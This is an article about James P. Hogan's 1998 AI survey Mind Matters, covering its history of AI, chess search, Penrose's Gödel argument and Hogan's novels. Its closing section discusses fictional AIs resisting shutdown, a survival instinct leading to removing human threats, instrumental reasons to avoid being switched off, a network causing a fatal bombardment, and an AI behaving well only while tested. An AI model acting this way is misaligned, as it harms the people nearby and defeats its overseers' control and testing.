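# James P. Hogan's Mind Matters: a popular survey of artificial intelligence

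## The book, its author and its history of AI research

*Mind Matters: Exploring the World of Artificial Intelligence* is a popular survey of artificial intelligence (AI) by the British science fiction writer James P. Hogan (1941–2010). Del Rey, an imprint of Ballantine Books, published it in New York in March 1998. The book covers the period from ancient logic to the robots and learning programs of the 1990s and discusses computer chess at length. It also covers the dispute over whether a machine could think, including the objections of the mathematical physicist Roger Penrose. This account is based on reviews from 1998, the publisher's description and library catalogues, not on the text of the book. The explanations of technical ideas are general background, and only what a reviewer reports or quotes is attributed to Hogan.

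### Hogan and the making of the book

Hogan came to AI from the computer industry. After studying engineering for five years at the Royal Aircraft Establishment in Farnborough, a British government centre for aviation research, he worked as a design engineer, a travelling sales engineer and a sales manager, according to Locus' obituary *James Hogan (1941-2010)* (2010). His employers included Honeywell and the Digital Equipment Corporation (DEC), which made minicomputers, smaller and cheaper machines that many laboratories bought instead of mainframes. In Strange Horizons' profile *James P. Hogan* (2003), he recalled travelling around Europe in the mid-1970s selling control and instrumentation systems, some the size of a room. He moved to the United States in 1977 to train DEC's sales staff. His first novel, which he wrote to win an office bet, came out the same year. He left DEC at the end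 of 1979 to write full time. He knew computers well and had years of practice explaining them to customers, but he wrote about AI research as an outsider.

In later life Hogan took up several contrarian causes, including the claim that HIV does not cause AIDS. His favourable comments on Holocaust denial, which the Encyclopedia of Science Fiction's entry *Hogan, James P* calls abhorrent, have seriously damaged his reputation.

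Sources disagree on whether *Mind Matters* was published in 1997 or 1998. The University of Southern Indiana library's record of *Mind Matters* (1998) gives the first edition a copyright date of 1997 and an imprint of 1998. It describes an illustrated book of 381 pages, with nine pages of bibliography. Open Library's *Mind matters* (1997) lists call numbers for both years and a Library of Congress number that begins with 97, which suggests that cataloguers dealt with the book before it came out. Some online references give March 1997 as the publication date, and a second Open Library record, imported from Amazon, gives June 1997.

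*Mind Matters* was published in March 1998, with a copyright from the year before. Kirkus Reviews (1998) covered it in its issue of 1 February and gave 1 March as the publication date, and Publishers Weekly (1998) reviewed it on 2 March. The book cannot have come out in March 1997, because it reports that the IBM computer Deep Blue beat the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov, in May of that year. Publishers Weekly described the book as written before the match. The physicist and science writer Fred Bortz explains in his review that Hogan had finished the text before the match began, and that the result was added through minor changes to the galleys, the proofs that publishers send out ahead of publication. The Publishers Weekly reviewer may have had only the galleys.

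### From Aristotle to humanoid robots

According to Kirkus Reviews, Hogan opens with several speculative scenarios about the future, including a car that finds its destination without human guidance and robots that evolve, in a sense, by building improved copies of themselves. He then turns to the history of AI research.

The history begins with Aristotle, who worked out in the fourth century BC which patterns of argument guarantee their conclusions whatever their subject. If all whales are mammals and all mammals breathe air, then all whales breathe air, and the argument still holds if nonsense words replace "whale" and "mammal". The reviewer for Kirkus Reviews calls this logic mechanistic, and a Venn diagram shows why. Three overlapping circles represent whales, mammals and air-breathers. The first premise rules out whales that aren't mammals, so the part of the whale circle outside the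 mammal circle is shaded. The second rules out mammals that don't breathe air, so the part of the mammal circle outside the air-breather circle is shaded too. The unshaded part of the whale circle now lies entirely inside the air-breather circle. These steps require no knowledge of whales, so a machine could follow them. Van Cleave (1998), in a review of *Mind Matters*, reports that Hogan explains Venn diagrams in the book.

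Deduction of this kind only draws out what the premises already contain. Induction, the step from particular cases to a general rule, goes beyond its premises and can therefore fail. Seeing a thousand white swans does not rule out a black one. Hogan's section on induction is headed "What's Induction? Let Me Give You a Few Examples", which is a fair joke, since learning a general idea from examples is itself induction.

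The other foundation Kirkus Reviews names is the Turing test. In 1950 the British mathematician Alan Turing proposed replacing the question "Can machines think?" with a test that people could carry out. A judge exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine, without seeing either, and has to decide which is which. The machine passes if the judge cannot reliably tell them apart. Turing expected that by about the year 2000 an average judge would have no more than a 70 per cent chance of identifying them correctly after five minutes. The test does not assess how the machine produces its answers, so people have argued ever since over what a pass would prove.

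Marvin Minsky, who co-founded the AI laboratory at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), recalled in *Why People Think Computers Can't* (1982) that most designers of the first computers meant them only for huge, mindless calculations. But Turing and a few other pioneers saw that the machines might go beyond arithmetic.

A second line of work had started slightly earlier. The publisher's description, which AbeBooks reproduces, begins the modern story with the "cybernetics" of the 1940s, the study of control and communication in animals and machines. The American mathematician Norbert Wiener named the field in 1948. Its central idea is feedback. A thermostat compares a room's temperature with the setting on its dial, switches the heating on or off to close the gap, and measures again. A person reaching for a cup does something similar with eye and hand. Using cybernetics, researchers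 could describe at least some goal-directed behaviour in terms of a sensor, a target and a correction, without referring to a mind.

But a thermostat cannot represent an argument about whales. For that, researchers needed programs that handled symbols as well as numbers. Kirkus Reviews places the major advances in the three decades before the book, with faster machines and more versatile programming languages. Lisp, which the American computer scientist John McCarthy designed in 1958, became the standard language of AI research. A Lisp program stores a fact such as "the block is on the table" as a list of symbols, which it can search, compare with other lists and rewrite. Since a Lisp program is itself a list, one program can also build or alter another.

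Ordinary language proved much harder to handle than these lists. In "the box was in the pen", grammar alone does not show whether the pen is for writing or for keeping animals in. Human readers can tell because they know how big boxes and pens are, but this is common sense that people don't think to state. One way around the difficulty was to limit the subject matter. Around 1970 Terry Winograd, then at MIT, wrote a program that could follow typed English instructions and answer questions, but only about a handful of simulated blocks on a simulated table.

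Three-dimensional model-building, another topic Kirkus Reviews lists, raises the same sort of problem for sight. A camera produces a flat grid of light and dark points, and a robot must work out which solid objects could have produced that grid before it can pick something up. Early programs looked for sharp changes in brightness, joined them into edges, and matched the edges with the outlines of known solids such as cubes and wedges. After a match, the program could fill in the faces hidden from the camera. This worked for clean blocks under good light but quickly went wrong with crumpled cloth or a cluttered desk.

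Another approach to AI is the neural network, a program of many simple connected units that learns by adjusting the strength of its connections. Each unit multiplies each signal it receives by the strength of that connection, adds up the results, and switches on if the total passes a threshold. Suppose a unit has a threshold of 1 and two inputs, each with strength 0.6. One active input gives 0.6, which is too little, but two give 1.2, so the unit switches on only when both are active. Raising each strength to 1.1 makes either input enough, without a programmer rewriting any instructions. In a large network, a training procedure compares the network's answers with the right ones and makes thousands of these small adjustments. Publishers Weekly describes the book as covering both technologies that model logical thought and those that model the brain's interconnected neurons. Researchers in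 the two camps competed for money and attention for much of AI's history.

The most recent part of the history covers robots. The publisher's description goes from prototypes at Carnegie Mellon University and MIT to then-current projects on humanoid robots and on duplicating the evolution of intelligence. The best-known humanoid of those years was Cog, a torso with a head and arms that Rodney Brooks and colleagues began building at MIT in 1993. Brooks hypothesized that human-like intelligence depends on having a roughly human body and learning from what happens to it. Aristotle's circles imply nearly the opposite view, since it makes no difference who or what shades them.

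### Chess and Deep Blue

Chess appealed to AI researchers from the start because playing it well seems to take thought, while the rules are few and nobody can dispute the result. Hogan covers the history of chess programs in some detail, and Kirkus Reviews mentions sample games between several systems and human masters. Nearly all the strong programs of the period used game-tree search, which the American mathematician Claude Shannon set out for chess in a 1950 paper. The program works through possible moves and replies, scores the resulting positions, and chooses the move that leads to the best outcome if the opponent also plays well.

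Suppose the program has two moves, A and B, and looks one reply ahead. High scores are good for the program, so the opponent will choose the reply with the lowest score. Move A allows two replies, which lead to positions worth 3 and 5, so A is worth 3. The first reply the program examines for B leads to a position worth 2. B is therefore worth at most 2, because the opponent can choose that reply even if others are better for the program. The program plays A without examining the other replies to B, of which there may be thirty.

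Programmers call this shortcut alpha-beta pruning. It reduces the work without ever changing the score of the best move. A typical middle-game position offers about 35 legal moves, so a search six half-moves deep (three by each side) leads to 35⁶ final positions, or about 1.8 billion. If the program examines the best moves first every time, pruning cuts that to roughly 2 × 35³, or about 86,000. Real programs fall somewhere in between, and programmers put great effort into guessing which moves to try first.

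The scores are less reliable. A program can rarely search to the end of the game, so it has to judge unfinished positions by heuristics, rules of thumb that usually give a good answer quickly but can be wrong. The simplest one adds up the values of the pieces, using 1 for a pawn, 3 for a knight or bishop, 5 for a rook and 9 for a queen. If the search stops just after the program's queen captures a pawn, the count shows a gain of 1, even if the opponent can take the queen in reply and turn that gain into a loss of 8. Programmers learned to continue the search through exchanges of this kind, but every program still has some depth beyond which it doesn't search.

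Van Cleave notes that one of the games in the book is between two computers, Cray Blitz and Bebe. Cray Blitz ran on Cray supercomputers and won the world computer chess championship in 1983 and 1986. Bebe, a rival from the same years, ran on hardware that its makers had built for chess. A game like this is a good example for a general reader because both sides' moves come from search and scoring, even when they look like a plan or a trap.

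Deep Blue used the same basic method at far greater speed. Kasparov lost the first game of their 1996 match but won the match 4–2. In the rematch of May 1997, an improved Deep Blue won 3½–2½, with two wins, one loss and three draws. It examined some 200 million positions a second on purpose-built chips, fast enough to search that whole six-half-move tree in about nine seconds without pruning. The AI pioneers Herbert Simon and Allen Newell had predicted in 1958 that a computer would be world champion within ten years, but it took about three decades longer than that.

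The rematch showed that a machine can reach the top of a field that people had long treated as a test of intellect, and can do so by means quite unlike those of a grandmaster, who considers far fewer positions and relies on a trained sense of which ones matter. The publisher's synopsis on Powell's site overstates the match's importance by describing it as a major event on the way to "the creation of a machine with a mind". Deep Blue's ability was very strong but very narrow, and its chips and scoring rules were of no use for draughts, let alone for the sentence about the box and the pen. Kirkus Reviews was more careful than the publisher and called the match a benchmark "at least to the general public".

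### Reception

Publishers Weekly found the book "comprehensive, timely and accessible" and enjoyed its humour, including a chapter called "Occam's Chain Saw", after Occam's razor, the maxim that one should prefer the simpler explanation. Bortz's review matches most of this one nearly word for word, including the three adjectives, the quoted jokes and a description of the brain. The magazine's review is unsigned, so Bortz may have written both, but either way they amount to one favourable opinion. Bortz adds that Hogan explains the importance of Deep Blue's win to people who cannot tell a rook from a knight.

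Van Cleave, writing in *Prometheus*, the newsletter of the Libertarian Futurist Society, called the book thorough and entertaining, "neither wildly optimistic nor pessimistic in its predictions", and compared it to Isaac Asimov's science essays. The venue was friendly, since the society had already given Hogan its Prometheus Award for fiction. But Van Cleave also had a practical purpose, reading the book while working on a story with an AI character, and singled out the pages on why machines have such trouble with common sense. Peter Heck (1998) and Tom Easton (1998) also reviewed the book in the science fiction magazines *Asimov's* and *Analog*, respectively.

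Publishers Weekly and Bortz found the book accessible, but Kirkus Reviews called it challenging. The Kirkus reviewer said the many diagrams and practical examples would help a nontechnical reader with Hogan's "often complex arguments", but thought people who already knew computers were its natural audience. This warning seems reasonable, since the book covers Venn diagrams, annotated machine chess and Gödel's theorem, a result about the limits of mathematical proof.

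## Whether machines can think: the book's view and Roger Penrose's objection

### What Hogan thought about machine minds

Van Cleave found Hogan's predictions neither wildly optimistic nor pessimistic, and a review in Kirkus Reviews gives some idea of what they were. The reviewer writes that a decent home computer could already outperform human experts in number-crunching and database management, but that other areas would probably remain human for many decades. According to the review, even the most optimistic researchers hesitated to predict that robots would ever replace the human brain as the main means of understanding the universe. These remarks are probably a summary of the book, since they come just after a mention that Hogan looks into the future of the field, but they are not in quotation marks and some may be the reviewer's own opinion.

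These predictions are about intelligence, meaning what a machine can do, and not about consciousness, meaning whether it experiences anything. Hardly anyone thinks Deep Blue enjoyed beating Kasparov. Someone could expect machines to match people at every task and still doubt that they would feel anything.

Neither the reviews nor Hogan's interviews settle what he thought about machine consciousness. In Prometheus' *A Sure Bet* (1995), he said that the brain centres that interpret perceptions cannot tell whether a signal comes from the body's nerves or from an artificial source. This treats the brain as a device with inputs and outputs, like the control systems Hogan used to sell. But someone who thinks that consciousness requires living tissue could agree, since a living brain would still receive the signals. In *The Hogan Interview, part 6*, Michael Grossberg asked Hogan what interested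 him about AI. Hogan replied that one of his novels raises "all the serious questions" about it, but he did not say how he would answer them. He had also written an essay called "Minds, Machines and Evolution", which a 1988 review, The Christian Science Monitor's *Science Fiction, Fact, and Fable*, calls stimulating without reporting its conclusion.

### Common sense and defective logic

Hogan also discusses common-sense knowledge, which readers need to understand the sentence about the box and the pen. Terry Winograd, who wrote the program about simulated blocks, gave another well-known example: "The city councilmen refused the demonstrators a permit because they feared violence." Grammatically, "they" could be either group, but readers immediately take it to mean the councilmen. If "advocated" replaces "feared", they take it to mean the demonstrators. The grammar is the same in both versions,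 so readers are relying on what they know about councils, protests and permits.

A programmer could try to write this knowledge down as rules, but two reasonable rules conflict here. People who refuse to allow an event usually fear what may happen at it, which points to the councilmen, but people who march past a hostile crowd often fear violence too, which points to the demonstrators.

In standard logic, a conflict like this is disastrous because any statement follows from a contradiction. Suppose a program contains the statements that "they" means the councilmen and that it doesn't. From the first, the program can derive "either 'they' means the councilmen or the moon is made of cheese", since an either-or statement is true if one half is. From this and the second statement, it can then derive that the moon is made of cheese.

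People manage with conflicting beliefs all the time, using whichever rule seems to fit and dropping it when it misleads them. In Hogan's paraphrase, Marvin Minsky held that programmers can make machines use "inconsistent or defective logic" too, and that "we probably have no alternative" if the machines are to be smart. Van Cleave adds that such machines would gain the heuristics they badly need for the real world, but could also be wrong as often as people are.

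### Genetic programming and the BRAIN

Programmers do not have to write every rule by hand. Genetic programming produces programs by repeatedly varying, combining and selecting candidates. Suppose the goal is a formula that gives 2, 6 and 12 when x is 1, 2 and 3. The computer starts with random formulas, say these:

- x × x, which gives 1, 4 and 9
- x + 3, which gives 4, 5 and 6
- 5 − x, which gives 4, 3 and 2

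It scores each formula by adding up its errors, which total 6, 9 and 15. It discards 5 − x, the worst, and breeds from the others by swapping parts. If the 3 in x + 3 is swapped with the whole of x × x, one offspring is 3, which has a total error of 13. The other is x + (x × x), which gives 2, 6 and 12 exactly.

Random changes, such as turning a plus into a minus, introduce parts that neither parent had. A real run may need thousands of candidates and many generations, and most swaps produce worse candidates. But a programmer who can score an attempt doesn't need to know how to solve the problem.

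Hogan speculates about this towards the end of the book, and both Publishers Weekly and Bortz quote his conclusion. He wrote that people would eventually use similar methods to provide "a supporting hardware system that could grow itself through applied genetic engineering". He suggested calling it a Biologically Reproduced Artificial INtelligence, or BRAIN. The joke is that a machine evolved and grown from biological material would be hard to tell from a natural brain. Hogan does not say in the quoted lines whether it would be conscious.

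In Discover's *Evolving A Conscious Machine*, a researcher named Harvey points out that people cannot analyse how evolved robots work. The article suggests that a similar mystery about our own brains "seems to leave room for the glamour of consciousness". Being hard to understand is weak evidence of consciousness, since plenty of unreadable software does nothing remarkable. But it matters for Penrose's argument, which depends partly on whether people could inspect the program behind their own reasoning and see that it was reliable.

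### The critics

Van Cleave mentions critics in the book but names none, and Kirkus Reviews names only Penrose. The philosopher John Searle opposed strong AI, the claim that a suitably programmed computer would have a mind rather than imitate one. In his Chinese room example, a person who knows no Chinese follows rules for manipulating Chinese characters and gives sensible answers without understanding them. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus argued that everyday skill depends on having a body and a feel for situations, which no list of facts and rules can capture. He and his brother Stuart wrote an essay on modelling minds and brains for the *Artificial Intelligence* issue of Daedalus. It is unknown whether the book discusses Searle and Dreyfus, or how Hogan answers them.

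Penrose makes a stronger claim than Searle. Searle accepted that a computer could in principle simulate everything a brain does, and denied only that the simulation would have a mind. Penrose (1990), in a summary of his book *The Emperor's New Mind* (1989), argues that a computer could not even simulate the brain properly. He regarded passing the Turing test as fairly strong evidence of a mind, but guessed that no computer of the present kind could properly pass it, at least in the foreseeable future. *The Emperor's New Mind* is therefore partly about what computers can do, and *Consciousness in Artificial Intelligence?* (2025) places his argument among the objections about a system's inputs and outputs.

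### Penrose's argument from Gödel's theorem

The argument starts from a theorem that the logician Kurt Gödel published in 1931. A formal system is a fixed set of axioms and rules from which theorems follow mechanically. Let F be a formal system with these properties:

- It is consistent, so it never proves both a statement and its denial.
- A machine can check its axioms and proofs.
- It contains enough arithmetic.

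Gödel showed that there is then a true sentence, G(F), that F cannot prove.

Gödel gave every formula and every proof a code number, so that "This is a proof of that formula" becomes a statement about numbers, which F can express. He then constructed G(F) so that it amounts to "F has no proof of G(F)". If F proved G(F), it could also prove by arithmetic that such a proof exists, which would prove the denial of G(F). A consistent system cannot prove both, so F has no proof of G(F), and G(F) is true. Adding G(F) to F as a new axiom doesn't solve the problem, because the enlarged system has an unprovable sentence of its own.

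Penrose thinks that a person who follows this reasoning has seen a truth that F cannot reach. His argument goes as follows:

1. Suppose that some computation reproduces all the methods by which mathematicians establish truths.
2. For any such computation, there is a formal system with the same theorems. Call it F.
3. Mathematicians trust their own methods, so they can see that F is sound, meaning that it proves only truths. A sound system is consistent.
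4. They can therefore see that G(F) is true.
5. But F cannot prove G(F), so F did not include all their methods after all.

Penrose concludes that mathematical understanding is not computation. A faster computer or a longer list of axioms makes no difference, because the theorem covers every such system. Since brains are physical, he concludes that some physical process in them must be beyond computation. He looks for it in the poorly understood border between quantum physics and the physics of everyday objects, though he says his argument does not depend on that suggestion.

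In a reply to critics of his later book *Shadows of the Mind* (1994), Penrose (1996) recalls that his views were probably close to strong AI until he sat in on a logic course at Cambridge in 1952–53. He had worried that Gödel's theorem put some truths beyond human reason. He was delighted to learn that it showed how to go beyond any system of rules, provided one could trust the rules.

### Can people know that their own reasoning is sound?

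Much of the dispute is about that proviso. F can itself prove the statement "if F is consistent, then G(F) is true", so a machine can follow the mathematician's reasoning that far. But F cannot prove that F is consistent, so people have an advantage only if they can see for themselves that it is.

People can perhaps see that a short list of axioms about whole numbers is consistent. But the philosopher David Chalmers (1995) points out in *Minds, Machines, and Mathematics* that a system able to reproduce all of a person's reasoning might be as complex as the brain. There is no reason to expect people to recognise such a system as consistent. If human reasoning is a sound computation whose soundness people cannot establish, they cannot see that its Gödel sentence is true, and Penrose's argument fails at step 3.

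Penrose tries to close this gap in *Shadows of the Mind* by arguing that people could check the axioms and rules of F one by one, and would be unlikely to rely on rules they found dubious. Chalmers replies that a simulation of a brain would not look like a list of axioms. Logicians can convert it into one, but a single "rule" might then be as complicated as a whole neural network. A program evolved through genetic programming could be just as hard to check.

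Penrose accepts that an uncheckable algorithm of this kind is logically possible but considers it far-fetched. It would have to settle questions that the standard axioms of set theory leave open, and nothing in our remote ancestors' lives selected for that ability. Natural selection could more plausibly have favoured a general capacity for understanding. This is a fair point about where mathematical ability came from, but it does not count against computation, because evolution could equally have produced a general-purpose learning program that people later applied to set theory.

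*Shadows of the Mind* also contains an argument that does not require anyone to inspect F. Penrose presents it partly as a conversation between a human, Albert Imperator, and a robot mathematician. *Roger Penrose's Gravitonic Brains* (Moravec, 1995) describes this conversation as a summary of the surrounding 200 pages. A mathematician supposes "I am F", meaning that F contains every method of proof available to people. If so, F is sound, and so is the larger system F′, which adds the statement "I am F" to F. The Gödel sentence of F′ must then be true, and F′ cannot prove it. But the mathematician has just derived it using only human methods and the supposition "I am F", which is all that F′ contains. The supposition must therefore be false, whatever system F is.

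Chalmers thought this argument free of the obvious flaws in earlier versions. He traced the problem to its assumption that we know for certain that we are sound, and showed why with an argument he credits largely to Daryl McCullough. In it, a reasoner who is certain of being consistent considers a sentence S that amounts to "I do not believe S". Believing S would make the reasoner inconsistent, because it would notice that it believed S while also accepting that it did not. Since the reasoner is certain that it is consistent, it concludes that it does not believe S. But that conclusion is S itself, so the reasoner now believes S and is inconsistent. The argument applies whether or not the reasoner is a computer, so Penrose cannot simply blame the contradiction on computation.

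Penrose answered that people can safely trust their own reasoning if they limit the claims it covers. He restricts his argument to sentences stating that a particular computation never stops. S is not one of these, so the paradox does not arise. He describes an imaginary reasoner that judges all such sentences correctly and trusts itself without contradiction, but he stipulates that it is not a computer. The example shows that a non-computational mind could know itself to be sound, but it does not show that human mathematicians have this knowledge. Gottlob Frege's work gives some reason to doubt that they do. He based arithmetic on principles that he took to be secure, and in 1902 Bertrand Russell wrote to him that they led to a contradiction.

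Artemov (2026), in *Provability of Consistency*, questions the other half of the comparison by arguing that a formal system can establish its own consistency. Gödel's theorem shows that Peano arithmetic, a standard formal system for whole numbers, cannot prove the single sentence "no number is the code of a proof that 0 = 1". Artemov gives a procedure that takes any number n and builds a proof, within arithmetic, that n is not such a code. Arithmetic can also prove that the procedure always works. Artemov regards this as consistency in its original sense and concludes that Penrose's argument fails. His result narrows the supposed gap between people and machines, but inferring that every case is true because every case has a proof still requires trust in arithmetic's proofs. A defender of Penrose could say that this trust is the insight that machines lack.

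### Minsky's fallible machine

According to *Limitations on Accurate, Trusted, Human-level Reasoning* (2025), the objection that people cannot be certain their own reasoning is sound goes back to Turing. A machine of Minsky's kind is in the same position, since it relies on heuristics, holds some conflicting beliefs and sometimes reaches false conclusions. Gödel's theorem applies only to consistent systems, so it does not identify any truth that this machine must miss.

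Such a machine could examine ordinary arithmetic, judge from long experience that it was consistent, and conclude that arithmetic's Gödel sentence was true. The judgement might be mistaken, but human mathematicians reason in much the same way. Even if the machine were wrong, its circuits would still follow their program exactly, just as a calculator can work perfectly and still give the wrong area for a room if someone has measured the walls badly. Hogan may not have made this connection himself. Van Cleave mentions Minsky's remark only in relation to common sense, and no reviewer reports Hogan using it against Penrose.

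Penrose had already answered the objection that mathematicians make mistakes. According to his reply, the computer scientist Drew McDermott (1995), in *Penrose is Wrong*, cited Alfred Kempe's faulty 1879 proof that four colours are enough for any map, which mathematicians accepted for eleven years. Penrose responds that they eventually corrected it, and that Kempe's work contributed to the successful proof of 1976. He argues that people can usually recognise their mistakes, given enough time, by comparing them with an ideal of correct proof, and his claim concerns what they could perceive in principle. He asks how people who were merely computers could recognise that ideal and work towards it if it is beyond computation. He also warns that if mathematical reasoning were fundamentally unsound, the whole of science would collapse.

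The warning seems overstated, since a reasoner could go wrong in the remoter parts of set theory and still be reliable in calculations about bridges and orbits. Penrose's question about correction is harder to answer. If a computer could remove all of a fallible machine's errors, the corrected output would form a sound system, and Gödel's theorem would apply to that system. But the machine could establish that the new Gödel sentence was true only with a guarantee that no errors remained, and human mathematicians have no such guarantee either.

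Chalmers rejects Penrose's conclusion without relying on human error. If error were the only answer to Penrose, he argues, people would have to be unsound to see that Gödel sentences are true, which he finds implausible. The objections from error and from complexity are compatible, however, because a mind could be a computation with a sound core that it cannot verify and still make mistakes in using that core.

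### AI mathematics in 2026

Recent mathematical results by computers bear on Penrose's claim, which is partly about what computers can do. In 2026 AI systems solved open problems in mathematics and computer science with proofs that other programs could check step by step, so computers can clearly do difficult and original mathematics. But a machine-checked proof is a derivation in a formal system, and Penrose accepts that a computer could produce any such derivation. He claims that people can also see that the system deserves trust, and can use that insight to recognize truths the system cannot prove. Gödel did something related when he turned the practice of proving into an object within arithmetic. *Assessing LLMs' mathematical abilities requires understanding the various mechanisms of mathematical creativity* (2026) calls this "reflexive mathematics", and argues that asking whether language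 models can introspect does not settle whether they can do it. If they can, Penrose's view will be harder to believe. But no list of theorems, whether proved by computers or people, could show whether he is right, because any finite list of truths fits inside some formal system.

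## How the book relates to Hogan's novels about intelligent machines

Hogan had been writing novels about intelligent machines for almost twenty years when *Mind Matters* came out. Strange Horizons lists four of them: *Code of the Lifemaker* and the novel that continues it, *The Immortality Option*, as well as *Entoverse* and *The Two Faces of Tomorrow*. *Realtime Interrupt*, about a simulated world, also belongs with them. Hogan, however, denied having favourite themes.

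At a convention in March 2002, Hogan said that science fiction isn't about predicting what will happen, even if it sometimes predicts a gadget correctly. He thought a story only about machines would interest no one unless the machines showed something about human beings. But a novelist still has to decide how a machine would go wrong or come to think, and in three of Hogan's novels those decisions involve subjects he also covers in Mind Matters.

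### A request without common sense

*The Two Faces of Tomorrow* (1979) opens on the Moon, where a ridge of dust and rubble forty feet high blocks the route of a planned mass driver, an electromagnetic track that hurls loads of rock into space. An older mass driver more than a thousand miles away already throws out sixty pounds of rock every two seconds. An engineer, Kal Paskoe, drives out to the ridge with colleagues and asks the computer network that manages lunar work to remove it. He types in the ridge's thickness and composition and the depth he wants cleared. The network prompts him for the job's priority, and he requests the best possible. It then prompts him for restrictions, and he replies that there are none and that it should just get rid of the thing.

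The network estimates 21 minutes. This baffles the men, who expected to wait days for digging machines. They guess that a ship with the right equipment must be passing, and decide to stay and have lunch in the team's second vehicle. But the network has aimed the working mass driver at the ridge. The first rocks hit as the men are walking between the vehicles, and one of them disappears in the blast while the others shelter behind the tracks.

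Hogan's figures are fairly realistic. A rock on a low path around the Moon would cover a thousand miles in about 16 minutes, so most of the 21 minutes would be flight time. Each load would land with the energy of about nine kilograms of TNT.

The network had the men's exact location, because it had calculated the ridge's position from that of their vehicle, using a satellite fix and a laser on the roof. It lacked the common-sense knowledge that people who want a ridge cleared do not want rocks landing on them. Paskoe never mentioned this because a human contractor would not need to be told.

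A programmer could add a rule against bombarding anything near a vehicle. That would prevent this accident, but not one in which the debris buries a power line or a load crosses the path of a spacecraft. Someone has to think of each rule in advance, but a clever system is attractive because it finds solutions nobody has thought of. Norbert Wiener, the founder of cybernetics, warned in 1960 that people who use a machine they cannot easily interrupt had better be sure that the purpose they give it is the one they really want. Paskoe's request shows how hard that is, even for a job as simple as moving a heap of dirt.

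### The test of Spartacus

The proposed remedy in the novel is a network with better judgement. According to Dark Horse's *The Two Faces of Tomorrow*, a manga version by Yukinobu Hoshino, the upgrade would give an AI unprecedented power to make its own decisions. This raises the question of how much control people can safely give a nonhuman mind. A system that can work out what people would object to might also develop its own objections.

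A team under Raymond Dyer therefore builds a self-aware AI called Spartacus and puts it in charge of a space station, where its mistakes cannot hurt anyone on Earth. The team then attacks the station with increasing severity to test its responses, and plans to shut Spartacus down and destroy the station if it gets out of hand. Fantastic Fiction's page on *The Two Faces of Tomorrow* mentions unexpected problems in switching Spartacus off. The publisher's summary of *Cyber Rogues* (2015), a posthumous reprint of this novel and Hogan's *Realtime Interrupt*, suggests that Spartacus might extend the fight to Earth. The novel's title refers to two possible futures, and in the better one people and machine intelligences live together as companions.

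It matters where Spartacus gets its wish to survive. According to SFBook's review, *The Two Faces of Tomorrow* assumes that anything worth calling intelligent will probably be self-aware, that self-awareness will probably lead to a survival instinct, and that this could easily lead to a wish to remove threats, such as people. Each step is doubtful. Human beings fear death because ancestors who didn't fear it left fewer children, but a machine built to run a network has no such history. It could be aware that it exists without caring whether it survives.

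In FictionDB's summary of *The Two Faces of Tomorrow*, Dyer's team instead programs the survival instinct into Spartacus deliberately. This makes the experiment easier to defend as a stress test, like loading a bridge far beyond normal traffic. It would test whether people could still control an AI that was determined to live, but not whether an ordinary AI would ever become so determined.

Writers on AI safety have since described another way a machine could come to protect itself, without self-awareness or a programmer's decision. A system with almost any goal has a reason to avoid being switched off, because it cannot reach the goal once it is off. The lunar network could resist a shutdown just because it had not finished clearing the ridge. On this view, Spartacus would not have been safe even if Dyer's team had left out the survival instinct.

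The test also has a weakness: Spartacus can learn, so every attack it survives gives it practice at surviving attacks. Gentle tests might end before Spartacus showed what it could do, while harsh ones could produce the dangerous opponent the team was worried about. The team also needs Spartacus to behave on the station as it would on Earth. An AI that understood that it was being tested could behave well until the testing was over, and no number of attacks on the station would rule that out.

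### Evolved machines on Titan

Unlike Spartacus, whose designers can at least argue about what they put into it, the robots in Hogan's *Code of the Lifemaker* (1983) have no designers, or none who intended anything like them. Hogan took the idea from a NASA report that included plans for a self-copying factory on the Moon.

The novel's first chapter, which Baen Books published online as *Prologue*, begins with an unmanned alien ship landing on a metal-rich planet. The ship builds a factory, the factory builds robots, and the robots build a second factory. Each factory then starts another, so the number doubles each round and would pass a million after twenty rounds. Nothing evolves at this stage, because all the factories work from the same stored plans and repair robots fix any faults.

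Radiation from a supernova then wrecks much of the ship's software. After drifting for a hundred thousand years, the ship reaches Titan, Saturn's largest moon, and starts building there because the programs that should have rejected the site no longer work. A faulty transfer sends the robots' blueprints into the robots' own memories and erases the originals. No robot has room for a whole blueprint, so the factory has to collect pieces from many of them each time it builds more.

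The factory's control program looks for ways to save effort because the aliens' accountants insisted on it. It finds that certain robots hold about half a blueprint each. It could save one complete copy, but it does not detect that option and begins to use matching pairs instead. Each new robot therefore has two parents, and comes off the line with half a blueprint that can later be combined with another half.

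The copies contain errors, and many of the resulting robots fall over and are scrapped. But a few inherit software that requests more of their own model from the factory and raises the urgency of the request until the factory builds them. Their descendants soon fill the production list. Metal is scarce on Titan, so the factories compete for parts, and robots that scavenge wrecks begin to take apart working machines as well. The machines that run away or fight back last longer. As Hogan puts it, "there could be descendants only of ancestors who left descendants". Factory Fifty does less well, because its own offspring dismantle it at one end and deliver the pieces to the other.

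Another fault leads to the most interesting step towards machine minds. One factory has no radio, so its robots must travel home and plug themselves in to receive instructions. Because they don't depend on radio, they can search for metal far beyond its range. Their small onboard processors find cruder solutions than a central computer would, but find them in time to be useful. Self-directed robots gradually replace the remote-controlled ones. A few years after the novel appeared, Rodney Brooks, who later began the humanoid robot Cog, argued for a similar approach. He built robots that reacted quickly to their surroundings instead of consulting a detailed central model of the world.

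The self-improving robots at the start of *Mind Matters* resemble the Titan robots. Van Cleave begins a review of the survey with the Titan robots but doesn't compare the two ideas. A robot that builds an improved copy needs a way to tell what counts as an improvement. But on Titan nothing judges the designs, and a change spreads only if the robots that carry it get built more often. Genetic programming falls between the two, since the changes are random but a programmer decides how to score them.

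The process on Titan would work poorly with ordinary software, because a random change to a working program usually breaks it. Genetic programming avoids much of this problem by swapping complete parts of formulas, so the result is still a formula. In 1990 the biologist Thomas Ray got short self-copying programs to evolve in a simulation called *Tierra*, but he had to design a simple machine language that tolerated errors. Parasitic programs soon appeared that used their neighbours' code to copy themselves. This result supports Hogan's ecology of predators and scavengers better than it supports the robots' later rise to intelligence, because *Tierra* never produced anything close to intelligence.

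In the novel that rise takes about a million years and ends in a civilisation of humanoid robots with kings, priests and heretics, who revere a creator they call the Lifemaker. One of them, the philosopher Thirg, gets into trouble for believing that the world is round. The robots' religion is partly right, because somebody did build their ancestors, but their minds arose from a chain of accidents that the builders would have fixed if they could.

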